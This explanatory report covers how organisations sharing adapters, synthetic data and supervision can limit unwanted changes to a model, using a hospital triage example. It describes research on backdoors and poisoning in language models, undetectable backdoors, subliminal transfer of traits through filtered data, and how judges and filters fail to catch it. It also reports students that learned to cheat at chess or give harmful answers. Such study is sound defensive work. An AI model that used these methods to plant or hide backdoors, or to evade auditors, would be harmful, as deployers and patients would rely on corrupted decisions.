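# Limiting how adapters, data and supervision from other organisations change a model's behaviour

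## What do organisations exchange when they build models together, and what does the receiver control?

In cross-silo collaboration, a small number of identifiable organisations build machine-learning models together while each keeps its raw data. Hospitals work this way because privacy rules restrict what they may do with patient records, and banks and drug companies do so to protect their customers and trade secrets. Instead of raw data, the partners exchange things made from it, such as trained parts of a model, artificial records, labels, scores, or text for a model to read. These are carriers, a general term for anything one party makes that another party's model trains on, loads or reads. The supplier is the party that produces a carrier, and the receiver is the party whose model takes it in.

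A receiver accepts a carrier (an adapter, data or supervision) because it wants its model to change. But it usually cannot check how the supplier made the carrier, and material that improves a model on one task can also change its behaviour elsewhere, accidentally or deliberately. How far the receiver can limit unwanted changes depends first on who the partners are and what they send.

### A few partners with known names

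The best-known method is federated learning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting in which several parties solve a machine-learning problem together, coordinated by a central server, while each party keeps its raw data where they are. In each round of training, the server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on local data and sends back the changed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the server merges the returned weights into the next model.

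The method was first used on phones. A phone network can include up to ten billion devices, which the server cannot address individually. A given device will probably take part only once, and 5% or more may drop out of any round. A cross-silo network typically has 2 to 100 members, and the server can identify each one from round to round. This helps security because members can trace a bad contribution to its source and trust that partner less afterwards. But in a network of five, one bad partner is a fifth of the membership, so merging dilutes its influence much less than it would among millions of phones.

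Current projects are small. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, describes an alliance of four US centres with eight pilot projects, one of them a model for deciding which patients with bone metastases should receive early radiation. In the drug industry, five companies fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on more than 20,000 private structures and merged only the resulting parameters. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the model they produced beat the strongest public model they tested by 11 percentage points. Swift (2025), the cooperative behind the banks' messaging network, ran a fraud-detection trial with 13 institutions, using artificial transactions. The joint model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Tests on real transactions are to follow. BNY's *Enhanced Anomaly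 Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI* describes a proof of concept with only two members, J.P. Morgan and BNY.

Partners may end up with one shared model or with a model each. *When To Adapt?* (2026), a study of medical imaging, considers adapting the shared model at each site, because a single model may serve some institutions badly when images differ a lot between them. According to the survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), the simplest way to do this is for each party to train the model it received a little further on its own data. Even when everyone gets the same model, each organisation has to approve it separately.

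The best evidence on how much the partners trust each other comes from *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025), an interview study of 21 people conducted between May and September 2025. Most of them worked on healthcare or finance projects or on platforms serving several industries. All of them said their projects run under legal contracts, which cover matters such as the training protocol, access to the model and penalties for violations. In every deployment, a single trusted coordinator merged the models and monitored the system. One platform developer said that its networks were not really using privacy-enhancing techniques at the moment, because the collaborations did not require them.

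These arrangements assume honest partners. Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract does not defend against an attack, but it gives the victim a legal means of retaliation and gives partners enough confidence to start working together. The victim can retaliate only if it notices the damage and knows who caused it, and a competent attacker would try to prevent both. The interviews cannot show how often partners misbehave, and about half the interviewees were at the proof-of-concept stage, but they suggest that security work has concentrated on preventing data leaks. The attack tests that Apheris describes, for example, check whether a trained model leaks members' data, not whether one member's update has damaged the model.

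### A hospital and three partners

In an invented example, a hospital runs a triage model, a language model that reads the note a nurse writes when a patient arrives in the emergency department and assigns an urgency level from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). The hospital measures any change against the version now in service, called the incumbent model. Three partners offer to improve it. A children's hospital sends an adapter, a small add-on to the model, trained on notes about young patients. A regional hospital group sends a synthetic dataset of artificial notes about chest pain, each with an urgency level. A university clinic sends a scoring model, which grades the triage model's answers during training.

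*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why such offers are attractive. A model trained on notes from other institutions was applied directly to notes from the Yale New Haven Health System, where the task was to find medical terms. The F1 score, which combines missed terms and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.397 for the unadapted model to 0.730. The researchers had labelled only 291 sentences from the new site, to imitate a hospital that is just starting. They did not test a hostile supplier, so the result measures the benefit but not the risk. It also suggests that the hospital with the fewest labelled notes has the most to gain from its partners but the least material for checking what they send.

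### Four kinds of carrier

Adapters come out of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task, as when the hospital takes a general language model and trains it on past triage notes. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer multiplies by

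W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The adapter has r(d + k) weights, far fewer than the dk in a full update, because the rank r is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a layer with d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, where W holds 16,777,216 weights and the adapter 65,536, or 0.4%. The medical sites in the study by Li and colleagues exchanged 41,943,040 parameters of a model with 8.03 billion, or about 0.5%. In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, Poudel et al. (2026) exchanged about 1.13 megabytes per cohort in each round.

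A small adapter can have a large effect. On one of the medical test sets, adapters of about half a percent of the model's size raised the F1 score for finding medical terms from 0.345 to 0.850, but nothing in the format limits adapters to improvements. The receiver can inspect every number in an adapter and see which layers it alters. It can also run its model with and without the adapter, since subtracting BA restores the original weights. But it cannot tell from the numbers what the adapter will do on a given note, or which notes the supplier trained it on.

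Synthetic data are records that a model generates to resemble real ones. In *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026), the organisations with enough computing power jointly fine-tune a language model under a mathematical privacy guarantee. The model then writes text in proportions that reflect what each organisation holds. The receiver of such a dataset can read and search it, delete parts of it and decide how to train on it. The supplier normally keeps the model that generated the data, along with any instructions given to that model. Reading the data is a limited check, because training on them can give a model a trait that no reader would find in them.

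Supervision is information about which answers are right or better, used to train the receiver's model. It may be a label (this note is level 2), a preference pair (two answers with the better one marked), a judge's score (a number that another model gives each answer so that training can favour high-scoring ones) or a teacher's probabilities. Training one model to imitate another's outputs or probabilities is called distillation. For example, if a partner's larger model puts 70% on level 2 and 25% on level 3 for a certain note, the hospital might train its own model to do the same.

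When an organisation receives supervision, it often owns the inputs, so its clinicians can label a sample themselves and compare their labels with the ones supplied. It can also test a scoring model on its own cases, but it cannot see the reasons behind the scores. Sometimes there is hardly any outside text to examine. In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues study a form of distillation in which the receiver's model writes all the answers and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each word or word fragment. Training then reduces the KL divergence, which measures how far the receiver's probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher's influence comes through these probabilities, so someone who inspects the training data sees only the prompts.

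Context is text that the model reads during use, such as a partner's treatment guideline placed in the prompt with the nurse's note. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its direct effect ends when the hospital removes it. The receiver can read and log all of it. Shah and colleagues found that context usually influences a model through framing, word choice and emphasis, which a reader can often identify after the model's behaviour has shifted but may well miss beforehand.

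### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means altering training material so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. If somebody marks urgent chest-pain notes as routine in the synthetic dataset, the triage model will learn to send such patients to the waiting room. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a model might triage notes correctly unless they contain a certain clinic's reference code, in which case it always answers 5. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers other than odd strings that researchers have used, including long text templates, topics and changes of language.

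Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. If the model assigns level 5 to 93 of 100 notes with the reference code, the rate is 93%. The hospital cannot compute this rate for a carrier it receives, because it does not know the trigger. The model's accuracy on ordinary notes may also look normal. Published rates come from experiments in which the researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

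Honest contributors can also cause harm. In the same survey's experiments, training on benign examples alone weakened the safety behaviour of models already trained to follow instructions. An adapter from an honest children's hospital could therefore make the triage model worse for adults.

### What stays in the receiver's hands

The hospital keeps its existing model and can record that model's answer to any note. It also has its own data, including notes that no partner has seen. When training happens on its premises, it decides which weights may change, how many of the synthetic notes to use, whether to mix in its own, and how much the judge's score should count. It has less control over the adapter, because the children's hospital has already trained it. The receiving hospital can scale the adapter down, train further, or decline it.

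The receiver can also audit an update before adopting it. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) run the current model and its proposed replacement on the operator's own traffic and count the decisions that differ, which requires no labels. The hospital could run last month's notes through both versions to see whether the children's adapter has changed the urgency levels assigned to adults. This comparison will miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in those notes. Where labelled data exist, some should be kept out of training and used for testing. In the Fred Hutch project, each centre holds back about 30% of its data for this purpose.

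The hospital's last decision is whether to deploy. It can refuse a carrier, postpone the decision, or use the new version for children only. An interviewee in finance told Kuo and colleagues that even an approved model needs continuous monitoring, because it may meet a standard in testing and fail it later.

### When the supplier does not know either

All of this would be easier with a reliable record of provenance, showing who made a carrier, from what and by which process. Suppliers sometimes cannot share that record because it may reveal the private data that the collaboration exists to protect. The record is also sometimes false. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on how to weigh reports from AI agents that may share sources, notes that participants with a reason to look independent can hide or falsify the origins of their material.

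An honest supplier can still pass on poisoned models or data, because it was once a receiver itself. The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues treats poisoning before fine-tuning as a separate stage, in which an attacker tampers with a base model and organisations further down build on it in good faith. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, count compromised participants as well as malicious ones among the adversaries inside a network. The regional hospital group might have generated its chest-pain notes with a poisoned model, and the synthetic text can carry the poison on. Signatures and attestation can help to establish who sent a file and which program produced it, but not whether the source was poisoned. The hospital's own incumbent model could also be poisoned. If its base model arrived with a backdoor, comparing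 new versions with the incumbent will not reveal it.

Agreement between partners is also weak evidence that their material is sound. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* points out that two carriers with no recorded ancestor in common may still share an unrecorded one. If the children's hospital and the regional group both drew on the same tampered collection of public notes and neither recorded it, the triage team would see two clean records and material that agreed.

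## What does it mean to bound a carrier's influence?

A receiver that cannot find out how a supplier made a carrier can still try to limit what the carrier does. A carrier's influence is the difference between how the receiver's model behaves with the carrier and how the same model behaves without it. The hospital wants to know whether the urgency level for a single triage note would have been different without the carrier, and how often this would be true over a month of notes.

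The comparison is easy for context and adapters, because the hospital can remove them. For a synthetic dataset or a set of scores, the hospital has to train a second model without it. Training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. The hospital therefore has to fix those choices or average over many runs before it attributes a difference to the carrier.

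Bounding influence means stating a limit that this difference will not exceed. A certificate guarantees such a limit under stated assumptions. The hospital can prove a limit for every corruption up to a given size, estimate one from its own traffic, or build its system so that the carrier cannot reach certain inputs or actions.

### Proof against every corruption of a given size

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, treat training and use as one procedure g, which takes a training set S and an input x and returns a label. The procedure is robust at that point if

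g(S, x) = g(S′, x′) for every corrupted pair (S′, x′) within the attacker's budget

The budget sets four limits: how many training records the attacker may alter, how far it may change each record's content, how far it may change each record's label, and how far it may change the input when the model is used. The last limit covers someone who inserts a trigger into a nurse's note.

Many certificates limit only how many records an attacker can corrupt, so the attacker may rewrite those records completely. The certified radius is the number of records an attacker can corrupt without changing a given answer. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows the trigger. For example, if the model's answer to a note with a strange reference code has a certified radius of 20, and the attacker altered no more than 20 records, a model trained without the poison would have given the same answer. The guarantee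 applies to each answer separately, so the answer to the next note may have a radius of zero.

Most such proofs rely on training many models on different parts of the data and having them vote, so a few bad records can change only a few votes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead certifies a given model and its training algorithm directly. It assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, the data and the training settings, so the guarantee does not depend on secrecy.

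The hospital doesn't have to trust its suppliers, but it must trust whoever runs the training and its own estimate of the size of the corruption. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers guarantees per participant and per record, which rely on different parties following the rules. Under the per-participant guarantee, a hostile participant may do anything to its own data and weights, but the central server must honestly limit the size of each update and add random noise. Under the per-record guarantee, every participant must follow the training protocol, including the hostile ones.

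That is a problem for adapters. The children's hospital trained its adapter on its own premises, so the receiver has no training run to reason about. Proofs about a finished model face a theoretical obstacle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some training methods a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. Any efficient test that passes the honestly trained model will therefore almost always pass the backdoored one too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found a class of deeper networks for which even unlimited computing power would barely help detect a backdoor. Both results concern restricted types of network, and neither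 paper plants such a backdoor in a language-model adapter.

### An estimate from the receiver's own traffic

A carrier's influence can be measured once the carrier is finished, as in the side-by-side audit that Usama and Qadir propose. The measure is the out-of-scope change rate, which is the share of inputs outside the declared scope on which the decision changes. The declared scope is the set of inputs on which the update is meant to change behaviour, and it has to be fixed before training.

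If the audit finds no changes in n notes, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 5,000 notes, the limit is about 0.06%. The rule follows because, at a true rate of r, the probability of finding no changes is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

Drug developers apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that a drug can still have a side effect that was not seen. The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limit is much looser because they contain fewer cases. If only 60 of the 5,000 notes concern pregnant patients, the limit for them is 3/60, or 5%.

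The rule assumes that the hospital chose n beforehand. If it instead keeps checking until the result looks good, it will approve too many updates. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, repeated checks with an ordinary bound passed 33% of updates whose true rate was at the 2% limit, when they should have passed at most 5%. Their tests allow continuous checking. With a limit of 2% and no changes seen, an update passes after 172 inputs if the operator set the limit in advance, or after 451 if the test leaves the limit open. The theoretical minimum is about 149 inputs, almost the same number as the rule of three gives.

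A count of zero is rare in practice, though. When Usama and Qadir ran unchanged models twice with the inputs grouped differently, tiny numerical differences altered 0.71% of one model's decisions and 0.95% of another's. At the lower rate, about 35 decisions on 5,000 notes would change with no carrier involved.

The hospital can rely on an audit like this without trusting the supplier's account of its training, but it has to trust that future notes will resemble the audited ones and that nobody used the audited notes to train or select the update. Some drift is tolerable. If no kind of out-of-scope note becomes more than three times as common as it was in the audit, the share of all notes with an out-of-scope change can at most triple. But an attacker can break this limit by sending a kind of note that never occurred before.

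### Why a low change rate does not exclude a backdoor

If triggers make up a share p of traffic and the backdoor changes nothing else, it adds at most p to the change rate. Let p be 1 in 100,000. The probability that an audit of 5,000 notes contains no trigger at all is

(1 − 0.00001)^5,000 ≈ e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.95

So the audit misses the backdoor about 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger, the hospital would need about 300,000 notes, or five years' worth for a department with 60,000 patients a year. It would then have to distinguish that one changed decision from the many caused by numerical noise.

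The audit's arithmetic is correct. A clean result supports a limit of 0.06% on the change rate, and a backdoor that acts on 0.001% of notes is well within it. But the average is a poor measure of the damage, because the attacker decides which notes carry the trigger and when. The attacker can withhold the trigger until the hospital has deployed the model, so the measured change rate may be zero even when the attack success rate is 100%.

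Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest provider and finds it accurate on held-out applications. The provider then sells applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits of the requested amount so that the classifier always approves the loan. Closer examination may not reveal the problem to the bank, because the same paper shows how to modify any classifier so that, without a secret key, finding even one input on which it differs from the original is computationally infeasible.

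Cruder backdoors are also hard to find by chance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The model still refused requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those followed by a similar-looking phrase, so a tester who came close to the trigger would probably have seen normal behaviour.

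### Limits on what a carrier can reach

A structural limit holds however rare the trigger is. The hospital could use the children's adapter only when the patient's registered age is under 16 and send every other note to the incumbent. No trigger in an adult's note could then activate the adapter. The hospital could also restrict actions, such as by always taking the more urgent of the two models' answers. A backdoor that answers 5 would then have no effect, but one that answers 1 could still fill the resuscitation room with patients who have minor injuries.

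This requires the hospital to trust the software that enforces the rule and the information it relies on. A supplier would find it hard to tamper with an age in the registration system, but might more easily fool a language model that reads each note and decides whether the patient is a child. Such a model also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it. Usama and Qadir calculated that a router of this kind would lose 10–25% of the wanted change, because the model recognised only 63–77% of in-scope inputs. The limit also gives no protection within the scope, so the children's notes remain exposed.

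### Wanted, harmless and harmful change

The hospital could reduce a carrier's influence to zero by declining it, but it would lose the improvement as well. For the same reason, a tight limit on total change is useless. The overall change rate is

(share of traffic in scope × change rate in scope) + (share outside × change rate outside)

One of Usama and Qadir's updates taught a model a new rule for filing news articles. News made up 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions about news, so it altered at least 2.1% of all decisions, not counting side effects. A 2% cap on total change would have ruled out the update because of the change it was meant to make.

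Changes outside the declared scope can be harmless or even improvements. Suppose the children's adapter moves a feverish infant from level 4 to level 2, which is what the hospital wanted. It also moves an adult with a sore wrist from 4 to 5, where clinicians would accept either, and an adult with signs of a stroke from 2 to 4, which could be fatal. An out-of-scope count leaves out the infant and counts the wrist and the stroke equally. It would also count a corrected mistake as a change. If the incumbent was already wrong about strokes, a carrier with no influence would not correct it. A bound on change lets the hospital know how much it has to review, but it still needs clinicians or labelled cases to establish whether the new answers are better.

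Some certificates depend on a judgement about which outputs are harmful. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes stability, which means that poisoning cannot change the output at all, from validity, which means that it cannot produce an output from a stated harmful set. Validity is easier to prove. In the paper's tests on a small language model, with five corrupted training records and slightly different sampling settings for the two measures, about 70% of answers had a provably stable first word or word fragment. For 99%, the attacker provably could not force the first piece of a particular harmful answer. Validity requires someone to list the harmful outputs in advance, which is feasible for triage, where the hospital can forbid levels 4 and 5 for certain symptoms, but much harder for free text.

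### One record, one dataset or one supplier

The usefulness of a worst-case bound can depend on its unit. A receiver should state its assumption about poisoned data as a number of records rather than a percentage. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A tolerance of 0.5% would allow 250 poisoned records in a dataset of 50,000 and 25,000 in a dataset of five million.

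But a limit counted in records may not protect against an attacker who supplies much of the data. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 records into 500 parts of 100, trained a model on each, and had the models vote on which software tool to call. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 records to make a different valid call win. That is a strong guarantee against a stranger who sneaks in a few dozen records, but a supplier of 10,000 records controls about 40 times the 249 needed. If the receiver mixes the records at random, each part will hold about 20 of the supplier's. The proof assumes that one bad record can corrupt a whole part, so the supplier could in theory control all 500 votes.

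The hospital can fix this by keeping each supplier's records together. The 10,000 records then fill 100 parts and can change at most 100 votes, fewer than the 249 needed in the median case. Ghitu and Wicker did not test such a split. Models that each learn from a single supplier may agree less often, which would shrink the radius.

Guarantees based on differential privacy, which limits how much one record can shift the outcome of training, fail in the same way. In its simplest form, a guarantee might ensure that altering one record raises the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.01, or about 1%. For k records the factor is e^(0.01k), which is 2.7 at 100 records and roughly 10^43 at 10,000. Because no probability can exceed 1, a factor that large puts no practical limit on the influence of a supplier that contributes 10,000 records.

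Using the dataset as the unit is safer than using the record, but a supplier can send several datasets. An adapter or a scoring model has to count as one unit however much data went into it, because its maker controls all of it. In cross-silo collaboration, the natural unit is usually the supplier, whose name the receiver knows. It is also the hardest unit to bound. Xie and colleagues could certify some predictions against about four hostile participants out of 200 on the easy task of telling handwritten zeros from ones. A network of five hospitals has far fewer honest updates to offset the noise that such a guarantee requires.

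## Why is inspecting the data not enough?

The regional hospital group's chest-pain notes are ordinary text, so the receiving hospital can ask clinicians to read them, search them for odd strings, or have a language model flag anything suspicious. These checks all look for content that could explain a later change in the triage model. But several experiments published in 2026 changed a model's behaviour with data in which neither people nor filters could find such content.

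### Owls in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that show no readable sign of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two copies of the same model. They told one copy, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. After discarding every answer that was not a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They then asked the student to name its favourite animal, wording the question in 50 different ways. It named owls in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before training. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

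Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which is known to make a model give hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. They then removed every number list the teacher wrote that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions such as "hey I feel bored". Students of well-behaved teachers gave harmful answers to fewer than 1%.

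In a more realistic version, the same teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The filter removed every solution that had a wrong answer or that a judge model found at all questionable, 56% of this teacher's output in total. The student still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, and some recommended murder. If the same holds for triage data, the hospital could confirm that every urgency level in a dataset is correct, and a model trained on it could still pick up an unwanted trait.

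Cloud and colleagues also put the number lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them, and the preference for the animal did not appear. This suggests that a model cannot detect the signal by reading the data, so filters that rely on a language model to do this may miss it.

### Why a shared base model matters

The animal preferences passed reliably only between models that started from the same weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed them to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said these two share a starting point. GPT-4.1 nano and the open model Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably pass them to each other, even for animals that each could pass to a copy of itself. This suggests that the number lists contained no hidden reference to owls, because a different model should have been able to use one too.

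Cloud and colleagues prove that some transfer is almost unavoidable when teacher and student start from the same weights. The argument is short if the student learns by reducing squared error. Suppose that a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's output then moves by about JΔ_T, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that takes one small step towards the teacher's new output changes its own weights by

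Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

where η is the size of the step. The two changes therefore satisfy

Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

So the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. The product is zero only if the teacher's step left the teacher's output on that input unchanged. Because the teacher's step improved its performance on its own training task, the student's step also improves performance on that task, or at least doesn't reduce it. If the teacher and student had different starting weights, their J's would differ, and the product could be negative.

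The theorem covers only one small training step, and it gives the direction of the change but not its size. In practice, transfer is inconsistent. Preferences for some animals passed between copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not between copies of the open models, and Cloud and colleagues could not explain why. They also describe their prompts as simplistic compared with real applications.

Partners who exchange adapters have to agree on a base model, because an adapter fits only the base model it was trained for. In cross-silo collaboration, a receiver therefore often can't rely on the supplier having used a different model as a safeguard. If the partners also exchange synthetic data from the same models, they meet the condition for subliminal learning.

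### Skills and backdoors

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits can also pass from a teacher model to a student. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words and had it answer 11,000 general instructions. They then removed anything related to spelling or counting and trained a student on the remaining answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. None of the instructions they tried raised the untrained model's accuracy above 29.8%. A model from another family gained nothing from training on the same teacher's data.

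They also planted a backdoor in a teacher that made it answer in French whenever the prompt included a female name. The teacher then produced number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. Students trained on these sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and to none of the others. The backdoor also worked for names absent from the teacher's training. If the hospital had searched this dataset for triggers, it would have found none.

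In a third test, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game produced number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, while the original model tried to in 10.9%.

These results show that such transfer is possible, which is all Dubiński and colleagues claim. Every student fell short of its teacher, and the backdoor rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs. In the chess test and the main backdoor test, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone. With text alone, the backdoor needed 4.5 million number sequences, 50 times as many as with probabilities, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the last checkpoint. A supplier that sends a few thousand notes could hardly plant a backdoor this way. The letter-counting skill, however, passed through 11,000 ordinary text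 answers, though the strongest result depended on an unusual choice of which layers to train.

### A trait that crosses model families

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed the need for a shared base. They had a teacher model briefly answer instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 general instructions of the kind developers use for fine-tuning. The teacher was under a hidden instruction to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then deleted every answer that mentioned the favoured target or that a judge model connected with it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. One record explains an API (an interface between programs) as "A software intermediary."

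The teachers were Google's Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students were the same two models, plus GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo-2, an open model from another developer. Draganov and colleagues tested the poisoning by asking each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. Students trained on clean data almost never named the target, while those trained on the poisoned data named it far more often in nearly all combinations of teacher and student, including those where the two came from different companies.

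They then tested eleven treatments of the data, including a control that removed 10% of the records at random. Some of the others relied on help that no real receiver would get. One judge model received a full description of the attack, including its target and examples. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned records, depending on the target. A less informed judge had flagged 7.8% of the records in a clean dataset, so these detections were no better than false alarms. In another treatment, a different model rewrote every answer. The table gives the share of answers that named the target after three of the treatments, with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

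| Student | Target | 10% removed at random | Fully informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
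| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judge lowered the average from 58% to 51%, and rewriting lowered it to 36%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of rewriting. In GPT-4.1 Mini, rewriting cut the preference for Reagan by more than two thirds. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But rewriting did not work reliably, and a receiver that doesn't know the trait cannot tell whether it has worked.

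Word-frequency checks did no better than the judge, with or without a clean version of the dataset for comparison. Four other methods, which looked for records with unusual numerical representations, left the poisoning with success rates between 30% and 82%. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison for all four targets eliminated the preference for Stalin, but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three targets.

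The attack's results were also hard for the attacker to predict. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin, perhaps because it would not adopt the role. In tests on three more students, the data in favour of Reagan worked in 96% of answers from Qwen3-14B but only 6% from Gemma-4-12B. For Catholicism, the figures were 12% and 38%. Draganov and colleagues then tried 30 public figures as targets. In the largest student, the share of answers naming the target rose by more than 35 percentage points for six of them, including Marie Curie and Neil Armstrong. It rose by less than 10 points for 19, and not at all for Pablo Picasso and Angela Merkel.

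Inspecting the data did not reveal the poisoning, so the researchers examined the finished models. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another and a third judges the conversation, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Plain questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of a model with an open preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. Writing the first words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting the model continue gave mixed results.

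Both of these methods did much worse when the preference had a trigger. Students then favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan, so an auditor who never mentioned him had little to find. The questions also suited the trait, whereas a hospital would have to think of asking whether its triage model favoured, say, one brand of heart drug. None of these experiments tested a medical decision, so it is unknown whether a bias in urgency levels can pass in this way.

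### Which signals can people see?

Number lists and written answers both passed on traits that filters missed, but they seem to do so in different ways. Shah and colleagues compared them with a score for each record in a dataset. For a prompt p and an answer r made up of n tokens (words or word fragments), the score is

score(p, r) = (1/n) Σₜ [log P(rₜ | p, s, r₁…rₜ₋₁) − log P(rₜ | p, r₁…rₜ₋₁)]

Here s is the hidden instruction, such as "love owls", and P is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The score measures how much more likely the instruction made the answer, averaged over its tokens. A score of 0 means the instruction made no difference on average, and a score of 0.05 means it made each token about 5% more likely.

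The score predicts influence well. Shah and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love various animals and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained copies of the model on the 10,000 lists with the highest scores, the 10,000 with the lowest, or 10,000 chosen at random. The highest-scoring lists passed on the preference most strongly, even for elephants and dogs, where earlier attempts had failed. For most animals, the lowest-scoring lists had almost no effect.

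Shah and colleagues also measured how strongly each answer activates the direction in the model's internal activity that separates, for example, cat-loving answers from neutral ones. Written answers that scored high on this measure passed on more of the trait, but number lists showed no such relation. They conclude that the signal in written answers has a meaning that a person could in principle recover, through word choice or tone, while the signal in numbers does not. This evidence is indirect, because a person reading an answer does not see the model's activity. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing wrong in their own poisoned answers, though they did not run a formal test with human reviewers.

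The two kinds of data also differed in how well they carried the signal between different models. When Shah and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on a larger one's output, choosing high-scoring written answers strengthened the transfer, as it did from Gemma to OLMo, but choosing high-scoring number lists did not. They treat the failure as a null result because transfer through numbers may not be possible between the two Qwen models, and they cite an earlier case in which subliminal learning did pass between Gemma and Qwen. On present evidence, the signal in number lists, which people are least able to see, is mostly confined to related models, while the signal in written answers can pass between model families but leaves traces that a person might recognise.

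If the hospital knew the hidden instruction s, it could use the score to filter out the records that s had made more likely. But it would have to guess the trait first, and if the supplier's bias is accidental, there may be no instruction to guess.

### How much poison is enough?

If a receiver cannot remove poisoned records, it can try to dilute them by mixing the supplier's data with its own. Two of the studies seem to disagree about whether this helps. Souly and colleagues backdoored models of every size they tried with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. When they varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5% in a further test on an existing model, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on the share.

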